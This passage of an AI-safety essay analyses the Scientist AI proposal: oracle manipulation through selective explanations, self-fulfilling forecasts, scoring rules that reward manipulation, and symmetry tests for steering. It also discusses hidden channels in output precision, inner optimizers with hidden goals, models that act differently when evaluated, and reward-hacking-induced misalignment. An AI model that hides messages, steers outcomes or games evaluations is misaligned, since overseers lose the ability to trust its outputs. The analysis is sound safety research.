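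This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis, in which preference training multiplies a tendency the model must already have. It also suggests that much sycophancy comes from imitation, at least in models of this size. The full Scientist AI design is also meant to avoid imitation, but the near-term version is a fine-tuned frontier model, so it would start with any sycophancy left from its earlier training, and the new objective would have to remove it.

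### The freedom that remains

The argument from uniqueness strictly applies only to a perfect Predictor. A real one makes errors, and errors too small to notice leave room for choice. Suppose the Predictor reports probabilities with 20 binary digits, and nobody can detect an error of 0.01. If the correct value is 0.80, it could output any of about 21,000 numbers, enough to hide a 14-bit message in each answer. If the Scaffold rounded every answer to two decimal places, only 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 would remain. Rounding would not help when a decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 0.80, and a Predictor with a goal could bias many such decisions in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such coordinated errors, but that is a claim about hidden goals rather than uniqueness.

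Users can read the statements the Explainer proposes as an explanation of the answer. The same number may have many correct explanations, so the Explainer has a different kind of freedom in choosing which one to propose.

Suppose a council asks how likely an old footbridge is to fail within ten years, and the correct answer is 20%. The bolts may have corroded and, independently, the river may have undermined the footings. The system can cite either possibility to explain its answer.

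| Statement shown | Probability that it is true | Chance of failure if true | Chance of failure if false | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bolts have corroded | 50% | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| The river has undermined the footings | 25% | 62% | 6% | 20% |

Every number in the table is correct. Suppose the council can afford only one repair, and that a repair makes the corresponding statement false without changing anything else. If the council sees only the first row, it will replace the bolts and reduce the risk to 16%. If it sees the second row, it will repair the footings and reduce the risk to 6%. An Explainer that favoured bolt manufacturers could therefore show only the first row and get the bolts replaced without stating a false probability.

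Fornasiere and colleagues argued that the part of the system that proposes explanations need not be neutral as long as the part that judges them is. The bridge example shows a limit of this argument. A neutral Predictor protects the 20% estimate from bias, but people also draw conclusions from the reasons given with it.

The Explainer's intended training helps in this case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests training it to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. Learning whether the river has undermined the footings would reduce the council's uncertainty by 0.24 bits on average, and learning about the bolts would reduce it by less than 0.01, so a well-trained Explainer would strongly favour the footings. However, the most informative statement is not always the most useful. "There will be a severe flood" might reduce the uncertainty even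 more, but the council can do nothing about floods.

Bengio and colleagues address a related worry, that an explanation could be plausible without supporting its conclusion. They reply that such an explanation will contain inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. Both rows of the table are consistent, so this penalty does not distinguish between them. Their Guardrail doesn't clearly cover the problem either, because its formula compares the risk of harm from releasing a particular number with the risk from releasing nothing, and leaves out the accompanying explanation. Designers could add the explanation to the formula, since the Predictor can estimate the effects of a text as well as those of a number.

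True but selective information can mislead even careful readers. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and can still become steadily more certain of something false. In one version, the chatbot presents only true evidence, choosing whichever piece best supports the user's current opinion. It caused fewer of these delusional spirals than a chatbot that could also make things up. Catastrophic spirals still became more frequent as the model's sycophancy parameter rose, and the increase was already significant at 0.1.

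Suppose five inspection reports on the bridge each double the odds that it is sound, and five others each halve them. Someone who starts at 50% and reads all ten stays at 50%, but someone who reads only the five favourable reports and takes them for a fair sample reaches odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. The Predictor's user would at least see the correct 50% beside the favourable reports and could ask why the two disagree, whereas a chatbot's user may have no probability to compare the reports with.

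Even when the system works correctly, the choice of questions can produce the same kind of selection. A campaigner can ask a hundred questions about the bridge and publish the five most frightening answers. The Scaffold can do something similar if it decides which aspects of a problem to examine. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to select by explicit, auditable criteria. This makes a biased rule easier to find, but the criteria don't bind users or govern what happens inside the Explainer, which is a trained network.

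Asking better questions is part of the remedy. The council can ask for the chance of failure if it replaces the bolts and the chance if it repairs the footings, and each question has one correct answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes that users be able to question any part of an explanation in more detail. Both remedies work best for people who already suspect that something is missing, because a council that had never heard of undermined footings would not know to ask about them.

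### Removing the benefit or removing the goal

The counterfactual oracle design doesn't require that the oracle lack goals or that each question have a unique answer. The oracle's reward is zero whenever people read what it wrote, so if it cares only about that reward, it gains nothing by persuading them. This holds even if it understands its readers perfectly and can write at any length. The same reasoning applies to explanations. The oracle has a reason to make them good if the automated system scores them after an erasure, and otherwise has no reason to make them either helpful or misleading.

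Scientist AI has no equivalent protection against a Predictor that turns out to have a goal. People read its answers, so the answers can serve the goal, and errors are penalized only during training. Users can ask the Predictor to assume that its output will be deleted, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes as a virtual sandbox. This assumption changes the correct probability, but people still read the answer. An honest Predictor would answer the hypothetical question, while one with a goal could take into account that somebody will read the reply.

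The older design has this advantage only if the oracle's sole goal is the reward its designers chose. If training also gave it a goal about later events, its readers would be as exposed to manipulation as those of a Predictor with the same goal.

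## Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle with no goals can still change the world, because people act on its answers. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the failure. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the idea to machine learning and formalized it.

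*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-fulfilling prophecies and predictions that become inaccurate because somebody made them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which may prompt drastic public health measures that reduce the spread and make the forecast look wrong in hindsight.

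The argument that Scientist AI has no room to manipulate people relies on each question having one correct answer. But when a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts, the question may have several correct answers or none.

### Two right answers, or none

Suppose a bank has a 10% risk of failing next month if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast below 30% reassures its customers and lowers the risk to 5%. A forecast of 30% or more starts a run on the bank and raises the risk to 90%.

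| Published forecast | Risk after publication | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A forecast is a fixed point, or self-consistent, if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here 5% and 90% are both fixed points, but 10% is correct only while nobody reads it. An honest forecaster could publish either fixed point, and the bank would probably survive if the forecast were 5% and fail if it were 90%. Studying the bank's accounts more closely would not help the forecaster choose, because the forecaster already knows how customers would react to each number.

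*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI could end up choosing freely among self-fulfilling prophecies. Heitzig argues that the problem is agency, because an oracle with several self-consistent answers must choose among them. Heitzig does not consider influence a problem in itself, since people consult an oracle to be informed and therefore influenced.

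Some questions have no self-consistent answer. For example, a second bank has an 80% risk of failing, or 20% if a regulator rescues it, and the regulator acts whenever the published forecast is 50% or more. A forecast below 50% is too low because the regulator doesn't act, and a forecast of 50% or more is too high because it does. The philosophy paper *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* considers an extreme case, in which a machine that can calculate the future is paired with a device that acts against whatever anyone predicts about it.

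The second bank has no fixed point because the regulator's reaction jumps at 50%. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that at least one fixed point exists if the probability of the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. For example, if the regulator's chance of acting rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%, the risk would fall in a straight line from 80% to 20%, and a forecast of 50% would be correct. There is exactly one fixed point if changing the forecast by ten points always changes the risk by, say, at most nine. Several fixed points can exist only if people react more strongly than this.

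### What accuracy scores reward

An oracle that tries to maximize its accuracy score has a reason to prefer some fixed points to others. With a squared-error penalty, a correct forecast *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). For the first bank, this is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.09 at 90%, so the oracle would publish 5%. That is good for the bank, but the oracle chooses 5% only because it is closer to certainty than 90%. If a run raised the risk to 98%, the expected penalty there would be 0.0196, so the same oracle would publish 98% and start the run.

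*Underspecification of Oracle AI* illustrates the general problem with a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. Evaluating the oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, which could be very dangerous even without a self-fulfilling prophecy. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic" imagines a forecasting system that is built only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* looks for actual cases of the problems in the story, including self-fulfilling prophecies and a push towards a more predictable society.

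A high score doesn't even guarantee an honest forecast. Suppose the chance of a run on a third bank is 30% plus half of the published forecast. The only fixed point is 60%, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%, and its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the oracle publishes 100% instead, the chance of a run rises to 80%. The penalty is then 0 if the run happens and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.20. The oracle therefore scores better by publishing a forecast 20 points above its own estimate.

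Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes depend on forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from publishing it was 0.10. This measure treats each list of five probabilities as a point in space.

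Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the optimal forecast as close as desired to a fixed point, if the influence of forecasts has a known limit. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously, and an error near one probability may be penalized far more than an equal error near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the optimal forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. Even where the rules work, the oracle still prefers some fixed points to others. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. In a model that includes audits, Chan constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

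Another approach is to score the forecast separately from its effects. *Performative Prediction* calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after allowing for its own influence on the data, and performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability that results from using it. One way to find a stable forecast is to start with any forecast, work out the resulting probability, use that as the next forecast, and repeat.

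Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the process starts at 50%, the next forecast is 47.6%, and later ones keep falling towards 10%. If it starts above 60%, the forecasts move towards 90%. This method doesn't favour either result, which Oesterheld and colleagues suggest could make an AI trained this way safer. But the starting point, which may be arbitrary, determines whether customers start a run.

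Stability is also a weak test of a forecast's value. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models find the model with the highest possible error once its effect on outcomes is taken into account. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that actively shape outcomes while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes. An excellent record therefore cannot show that an oracle has not influenced the events it predicted.

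Consequence-invariant training keeps these incentives out of Scientist AI, but it does not tell anyone which of two fixed points to publish.

### From a hypothetical world to an intervention

The Scientist AI proposal of 2025 mostly avoided the choice. It suggested asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is similar, since they score it on answers that nobody reads. For the first bank, the answer would be 10%. This is useful to a regulator deciding whether the bank needs help, because it is the risk if nobody intervenes. It is less useful to customers who read it in a newspaper, because the risk is 5% by the time they have reacted.

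The error would have been larger if the risk had been 35% with no forecast published and customers had reacted in the same way, because publishing that figure would have raised the risk to 90%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore suggests that a second instance of the AI predict what would happen if people saw the first one's answer. If publication would cause harm or break ethical guidelines, for example by influencing an election, the system withholds the answer rather than changing it. In the 35% example, customers would get no forecast.

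Questions about a hypothetical world also need careful wording. The 2025 paper allows questions about a world where the AI doesn't exist and about one where it exists but has no effect. If the AI doesn't exist, people who want a forecast may build another AI, whose published forecasts would influence them. A hypothetical world where only this one answer is deleted differs less from the real one.

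In 2026, Bengio and colleagues chose to model the effects of publication directly. They write *Q* for the Predictor and *Q̃* for what the system actually releases, which may be a number or a refusal to answer. For a question *y* in context *x*, they require the released number *q* to satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*)).

The "do" symbol comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets a quantity from outside instead of observing it. The equation requires the Predictor to still answer *q* after it accounts for the system having released *q*.

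Observing a warning provides evidence about a bank's condition that setting the warning does not. Suppose 10% of banks are weak, and an agency issues warnings about 80% of weak banks and 5% of sound ones. Somebody who observes a warning should raise their probability that the bank is weak from 10% to 64%. If the agency instead issues a warning at random, as a test, it learns nothing about the bank's condition, so its probability should stay at 10%, although the warning could still start a run. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that an intervention on *Q̃* change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future. Otherwise the Predictor could treat its own hypothetical warning as evidence that the bank was already weak.

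With this approach, each question put to the Predictor again has a single correct answer. The answer to "What is the risk if the system publishes 5%?" is 5%, and if the question specifies 90% instead, the answer is 90%. When a question doesn't mention the published number, the Predictor has to average over the numbers the system might publish. If it considered every number from 0 to 1 equally likely, it would answer 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.645. Publishing 64.5% would make the risk 90%, so that answer is not a fixed point.

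The Predictor needs training examples that show how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. They also require that no training signal pass back to the Predictor through the released answer. To answer a question about a real bank, the Predictor would have to generalize from these examples and from historical records.

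The Predictor could easily be wrong about how customers react to a forecast, and the equation would not reveal the error because it checks the released number against the Predictor's estimates, not against customers' actual behavior. Suppose the Predictor estimates that bank runs begin at a forecast of 30%, but customers have become nervous and now panic at 4%. The system would publish a forecast of 5%, which would appear self-consistent but raise the real risk to 90%.

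The equation also deals with only one released answer at a time. If the system publishes forecasts for two banks that compete for the same depositors, the right forecast for one may depend on the published forecast for the other. A system that checked each forecast separately could publish an inconsistent pair. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether their safety guarantee holds when several Predictors interact.

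### Who chooses the forecast

The Predictor can predict what would follow from each possible release, but the Scaffold, the explicit code around it, chooses between them. The Scaffold looks for numbers that satisfy the equation. If it finds several, it must choose by explicit, audited criteria. If there are none, it can release a number that comes close. Acceptable criteria include the training objective, calibration on the fixed dataset, how nearly a number satisfies the equation, and the predicted probability of harm.

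For the first bank, 5% and 90% both satisfy the equation, and the Predictor gets the same training score whichever one the Scaffold releases. Predicted harm is lower with 5%, so a Scaffold that minimizes it would publish 5%. The odds of failure are 1/9 if no forecast is published. The Guardrail would probably also reject the 90% forecast, because publishing it would raise those odds to 9, a factor of 81. Publishing 5% would lower them to 1/19.

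This is steering, since the system picks the forecast that is better for the bank. But moving the choice into the Scaffold lets people read the rule, test it on past cases and hold its designers responsible, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a neural network's weights. The Predictor also has no official part in the choice, so its training doesn't need to include a view on whether banks should survive.

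The harm criterion doesn't help when people disagree about what is harmful. Suppose voters like to back a winner, and an election forecast would be correct whether it gave one candidate an 80% chance or a 20% chance. Both numbers are fixed points, and the harm criterion can be used to choose between them only if someone has decided that one candidate's victory is a harm. Choosing by coin toss would be neutral between the candidates, but the forecast would still influence the election. The Scaffold could refuse to answer, as the 2025 paper suggests for elections, but then voters would have no forecast. Heitzig proposes that an oracle give a set of values instead of a single number, so it doesn't have to pick one. People would react to a published set too, so it would also have to remain correct after they did.

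A criterion for choosing forecasts can sound purely technical and still affect what happens. For the second bank, no forecast is self-consistent. If the Scaffold uses whole percentages and picks the number with the smallest error, it will publish 50%. The regulator then rescues the bank, the risk falls to 20%, and the forecast is 30 points too high. The next best choice is 49%, but then there is no rescue, the risk is 80%, and the forecast is 31 points too low.

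If the regulator becomes better at rescuing banks and can reduce the risk to 15%, the error from publishing 50% grows to 35 points, while the error from publishing 49% is still 31. Under the same rule, the system now publishes 49%, the regulator does nothing, and the bank will probably fail. The Guardrail would not necessarily block this forecast if the risk would also be 80% without one, since publishing it leaves the bank no worse off. An auditor who looked only at the rule would see a reasonable attempt to minimize error, and would find the problem only by asking what would happen after each candidate number was published. The Scaffold would need a rule that gives avoiding harm priority over small differences in error.

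The Scaffold's choice still depends on the Predictor's estimates. If the estimated risk of harm is 1.0% for one fixed point and 1.1% for another, an error of less than a quarter of a percentage point could reverse their order. A Predictor with a hidden goal could use such errors to influence the choice, even though the code that makes the choice is public.

More complicated answers would give the Scaffold many more candidates to choose from. It can test all 101 whole percentages, but it can't test every long written prediction, and some of those may lead people to do things that nobody had considered. *Predicting perverse donors* calls these possibilities "exotic corners". It argues that a purely predictive AI might reach them through the effects of its predictions, depending on how self-confirming these corners are and how well the AI can explore them. Scientist AI would leave that exploration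 to the Scaffold, so designers could limit it by restricting which candidates the Scaffold considers.

### A symmetry test for steering

Bengio and colleagues also want to define mathematically what it means for a Predictor not to prefer one future to another. Their stricter definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. A Predictor without preferences should not be affected by swapping possible futures with one another, as long as the swap leaves the past unchanged and turns every event into one with the same prior probability. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, exchanging heads and tails changes neither the past nor the prior, so the Predictor must give both the same probability.

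Let σ be such a swap, let *σy* be the event that *y* becomes, and let 𝒞 be the set of all swaps that preserve the prior *P*₀ and fix the past. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*) for every σ in 𝒞,

whenever the Predictor can answer both questions. The set 𝒞 includes rearranging future random events and reversing any selection of future coin tosses. It also includes exchanging self-consistent forecasts of equal prior probability.

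The Bayesian posterior passes this test. It is the joint prior probability of *x*, *y* and the data, divided by the joint prior probability of *x* and the data. A swap does not change the data, because they are in the past, and it does not change either prior probability. A Predictor that always answers 50% also passes, so the test detects certain preferences but does not measure accuracy.

The main example is a random walk. A counter stands on a whole number and moves one step to the right or left at each turn. The Predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right, and its published forecast determines the actual probability. Any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the actual probability, so every number in that range is a fixed point. A forecast below the range produces a probability of 1/4, and one above it produces 3/4.

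A Predictor with the goal of moving the counter to +10 could correctly forecast 3/4 whenever the counter was left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it was right of +10. Starting from 0, the counter would move right by half a step per turn on average, reach +10 after about 20 turns, and then stay nearby.

To apply the test, reverse every future random event and replace each published forecast *q* with 1 − *q*. This turns the walk into its mirror image, with left and right exchanged. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

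*Q*(right | position *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | position −*z*).

If it forecasts 3/4 at +5, it must forecast 1/4 at −5 and 1/2 at 0. The table below applies this to three ways of steering.

| Position | Steer to +10 | Steer to 0 | Steer to the nearer of +10 and −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| −5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| +15 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
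| Passes the test | No | Yes | Yes |

Steering the counter to +10 from every position fails the test, because the forecasts at +5 and −5 are not mirror images. In the last column, the Predictor pushes the counter towards a target, but which target is random, because the first step from 0 is equally likely to go either way.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to the protection that symmetry gives. The symmetry does not prevent steering towards a target that it leaves unchanged, such as 0, which is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection also depends on how many symmetries turn an event into separate events that the Predictor's language can describe, which they call a critical caveat but do not analyse.

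More symmetry can remove the first limit. In a second example, the positions form a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a random draw after deployment shifts the counter's starting point. Each position then has the same probability and can change places with any other. An invariant Predictor can't distinguish between the positions, so it can't steer towards any one of them.

Most real questions are less symmetrical than this. A run on the first bank and a quiet month have different causes and different probabilities, so simply exchanging them would change the prior. That exchange is therefore not in 𝒞, and it gives the test no grounds to forbid a preference for one over the other.

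The result also depends on the prior over published forecasts. In the random walk, Bengio and colleagues assume that every possible forecast is equally likely before the system publishes one. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that steer the counter to +10, the posterior would predict exactly those forecasts and their effects. Like every posterior, it would pass the test, even though the counter went to +10. Bengio and colleagues accept that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way.

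The proposal requires the training process to treat mirror-image Predictors alike. It doesn't require the trained Predictor itself to be symmetrical, because a real network starts with asymmetric errors and may never lose all of them. An objective that rewards one of two equally likely futures fails this requirement, since exchanging the futures would change the score. But a symmetrical process can have an asymmetrical result, just as a pencil balanced on its point must fall in some direction. If the starting networks are also symmetrical on average, training is as likely to produce a Predictor that steers to +10 as one that steers to −10, but it could still produce either.

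Even if the Predictor passes the test, the Scaffold can still steer the outcome. The Predictor would correctly answer 3/4 when asked what would happen if the system published 3/4, and 1/4 when asked about publishing 1/4. A Scaffold could use those answers to take the counter to +10, and the audit of its criteria would be the only safeguard.

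## Goals that training might produce inside the Predictor

Auditing the Scaffold can reveal how it chooses between forecasts, but not whether the Predictor has a goal of its own. Consequence-invariant training never rewards such a goal but might still produce one, because it selects a network by its answers, and networks that work very differently inside can give the same answers.

Answering hard questions takes search. To predict a chess grandmaster's next move, for example, a network probably has to look for good moves itself. The goal of that search is to win the game, but the network uses it only to forecast what the grandmaster will do. The danger is an inner optimizer that uses a similar search to choose the network's own outputs by their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues trace this worry to *Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems*, a 2019 paper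 by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. Yudkowsky had already argued that an oracle must contain a powerful optimization process. The newer worry is that training could produce such a process without anyone noticing it or choosing its aims.

Forum writers disagree about whether training would favour a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses by consequences. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a critic objects that the post imagines an agent trapped in a box and told to make its predictions match reality, whereas developers normally fit a predictor to past observations and then extrapolate. Another participant answers that the model that best predicts the data is still likely to be a consequentialist, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The critic is right that fitting past data gives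 a network no reward for changing the world. But general-purpose search may be an efficient way to fit the data, and a network that can search for a grandmaster's best move already has much of what it would need to pursue a goal of its own.

Boxing, resets and restrictions on questions, all precautions in *Thinking inside the box*, would still work against an inner optimizer because they don't depend on where its goal came from. Utility indifference and limits of time or space do depend on the goal's origin, because they change a utility function that designers have written, and a goal that arises in training is not part of that function. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that their oracle had goals, so they didn't need to estimate how likely a dangerous goal was, whereas Bengio and colleagues try to show that the probability is small.

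### Dangerous Predictors

The argument treats intention as a pattern in behaviour, in which a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. It therefore doesn't require anyone to find an inner optimizer in the network's weights. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, a player who moves at random has a 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, chance of winning. Bengio measures agency by the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits. Predictors that bias their answers to gain power would then occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all Predictors.

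The 2026 paper develops this idea into a theorem about a harmful event *H* that the designers specify. *H* might be the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying its weights to an outside server. The Guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a threshold α. To bring about *H*, the Predictor would therefore have to underestimate the harm many times.

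Write logit *p* for ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of a probability *p*. The residual risk of a Predictor *Q* is

*a*(*Q*) = logit *P*ₙ(*H* | the system uses *Q* with the Guardrail) − logit *P*ₙ(*H* | the system never answers),

with negative values counted as zero. The Predictor is dangerous if *a*(*Q*) exceeds a limit *A*_safe that the designers have chosen. For example, if *H* has a probability of 1% when the system never answers and 4% when it uses *Q*, the residual risk is ln(99/24), or about 1.4. That Predictor is dangerous if the limit is 1 and acceptable if it is 2.

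These probabilities come from the posterior, *P*ₙ, not the true state of the world, so a Predictor that causes some hazard may count as safe if the data give no hint of that hazard. The definition also assumes that the posterior is a trustworthy standard, which it might not be if it contained hostile agents. Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse and ordinary, uncoordinated mistakes. They restrict the argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones, because if a single common error could cause *H*, dangerous Predictors would not be rare.

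### The bound and its proof

Training starts from a network with random weights, and most such networks are useless and harmless. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of the training objective *J*, and compare Predictors within the same band. One band might contain every Predictor with *J* between 0.30 and 0.31. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they may be wrong about different things.

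The theorem uses two quantities:

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction in any band, at any stage.

Let 𝒜 be the set of dangerous Predictors, ν₀ the distribution of Predictors before training and νₜ the distribution after *t* steps. For every band *B*, the two definitions give

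νₜ(𝒜 | *B*) ≤ *C*_bad × ν₀(𝒜 | *B*) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the left-hand side over the bands, weighted by the probability that training has reached each one. An average of numbers that are all at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell is also at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. Hence

νₜ(𝒜) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The proof holds at every step of training, so it also covers a network that developers deploy before training finishes. Whether it is reassuring depends on the size of the two factors. Suppose one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, so *R*_shell is 10⁻⁹.

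| *C*_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁹ | 1, which rules out nothing |

The theorem requires only that *C*_bad be finite, so the proof holds even for finite values that make the limit useless.

The limit can also be much higher than the real probability, because the two worst cases may come from different bands. Suppose one band has a dangerous fraction of 10⁻⁹ that training multiplies by 10, and another has a fraction of 10⁻¹⁵ that training multiplies by 10⁶. After training, the fractions are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. But the theorem multiplies the larger initial fraction by the larger multiplier, which gives a limit of 10⁻³. Bengio and colleagues also prove a sharper version that treats each band separately, which would give a limit of 10⁻⁸ in this example.

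### Ten thousand coordinated errors

To give a sense of how small *R*_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that serves as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at first. They assume that this would take a long period of gradual influence, during which the Guardrail would have to misjudge 100 important messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

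0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent. *R*_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that produce the whole pattern, however their errors are related. This caveat matters because the answer is very different if errors share causes. In every row below, each individual error still has a probability of 1%.

| How the errors are related | Fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 |
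|---|---|
| All are independent | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| The 100 errors about one user occur together, but users are independent | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| All occur together | 10⁻² |

Errors in different conversations could share a cause. For example, a Predictor that had learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless would misjudge the important messages in every conversation. If one Predictor in a million had this flaw, and the flaw was enough to cause the harm, *R*_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, however unlikely the same errors would be if they were independent.

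Something like this may have happened in existing models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a 2025 finding by Anthropic that language models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tasks. But *reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an rl only* reports that an open-source reproduction with four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters found consistent cheating, while the wider misbehaviour did not appear reliably across models or runs. All of these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI avoids. The finding is therefore evidence that errors can share a cause, but it does not show that a Predictor would learn this particular habit of cheating.

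Errors that share a cause are also easier to correct. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. If those questions expose the belief that dependence is harmless, correcting that belief removes all 10,000 errors. If the errors were independent, training would have to find and correct each one separately.

An inner optimizer would also be a single cause of many errors, but it could be harder to expose because it might answer correctly in training and make errors only when it recognized a real conversation, perhaps from a date later than anything in the dataset. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing models can sometimes tell when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. The Predictor would be able to recognize such a clue in the question even though it keeps no memory between queries.

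### Rare things that training finds

Accurate Predictors are rare too. If a random Predictor has a 1% chance of being close to the posterior on any given question, its chance of being close on 10,000 independent questions is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, by the same arithmetic as in the chatbot example. Yet the design depends on training finding such a Predictor. Good Go players are similarly rare among random networks, and training found one in AlphaGo.

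Being rare at the start is therefore no protection against anything that training selects. The loss bands partly address this by separating the search for accuracy from the search for danger. The theorem holds however efficiently training moves a Predictor from a high-loss band to a low-loss one. The remaining concern is that training might favour dangerous Predictors over others with equal loss, so the safety argument depends mostly on *C*_bad.

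Bengio and colleagues expect *C*_bad to be small. The objective rewards a good fit to the data, consistency and closeness to the posterior, none of which identifies a dangerous Predictor. A dangerous Predictor also has to make coordinated errors while remaining accurate enough to stay in its band. Training could concentrate on such Predictors only if something that influences the algorithm, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, were correlated with danger. They consider a strong correlation unlikely because nothing in training measures danger directly.

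The argument is plausible, but an accidental correlation could still be large. Suppose one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in some band. Among the few that contain a general planning mechanism, one in a thousand is dangerous, because such a mechanism can more easily come to pursue a goal of its own. If planning is so useful for predicting people that training nearly always produces it, about one trained Predictor in a thousand will be dangerous. *C*_bad would then be about a million, even though no step of training rewarded danger. This example expresses the worry about consequentialists in the theorem's terms, and ruling it out would take evidence about how real networks learn.

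The symmetry requirement gives limited help here, because many of the harms that people worry about have no equally likely, harmless counterpart.

### The geometry of errors

Bengio and colleagues also use geometry to argue that dangerous Predictors are rare. Treat a Predictor's error on each question as one coordinate of a point. Predictors with the same total squared error then lie on a sphere in a space with as many dimensions as there are questions. With *d* dimensions, of which *m* concern the harm, a random point has on average a share *m*/*d* of its squared error in those *m* dimensions. The probability that the share is at least some larger value *v* is no more than

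exp[−(*d*/2) × *D*], where *D* = *v* ln(*vd*/*m*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *m*/*d*)).

If 100 of 10,000 questions concern the harm, those questions account for 1% of the Predictor's error on average. The limit is about 3 in a billion if a dangerous Predictor needs at least 2% of its error on those questions, and about 10⁻⁹⁰ if it needs at least 5%. The limit depends heavily on the required share, which nobody has measured for a real harm. A Predictor that made many ordinary errors elsewhere might need only a small share of its total error on those questions to be dangerous.

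The sharper version of the theorem then makes allowance for training. In simplified form, the dangerous fraction within a band after training is at most

exp(*K* + *K*₀ + ln *N* − *S*).

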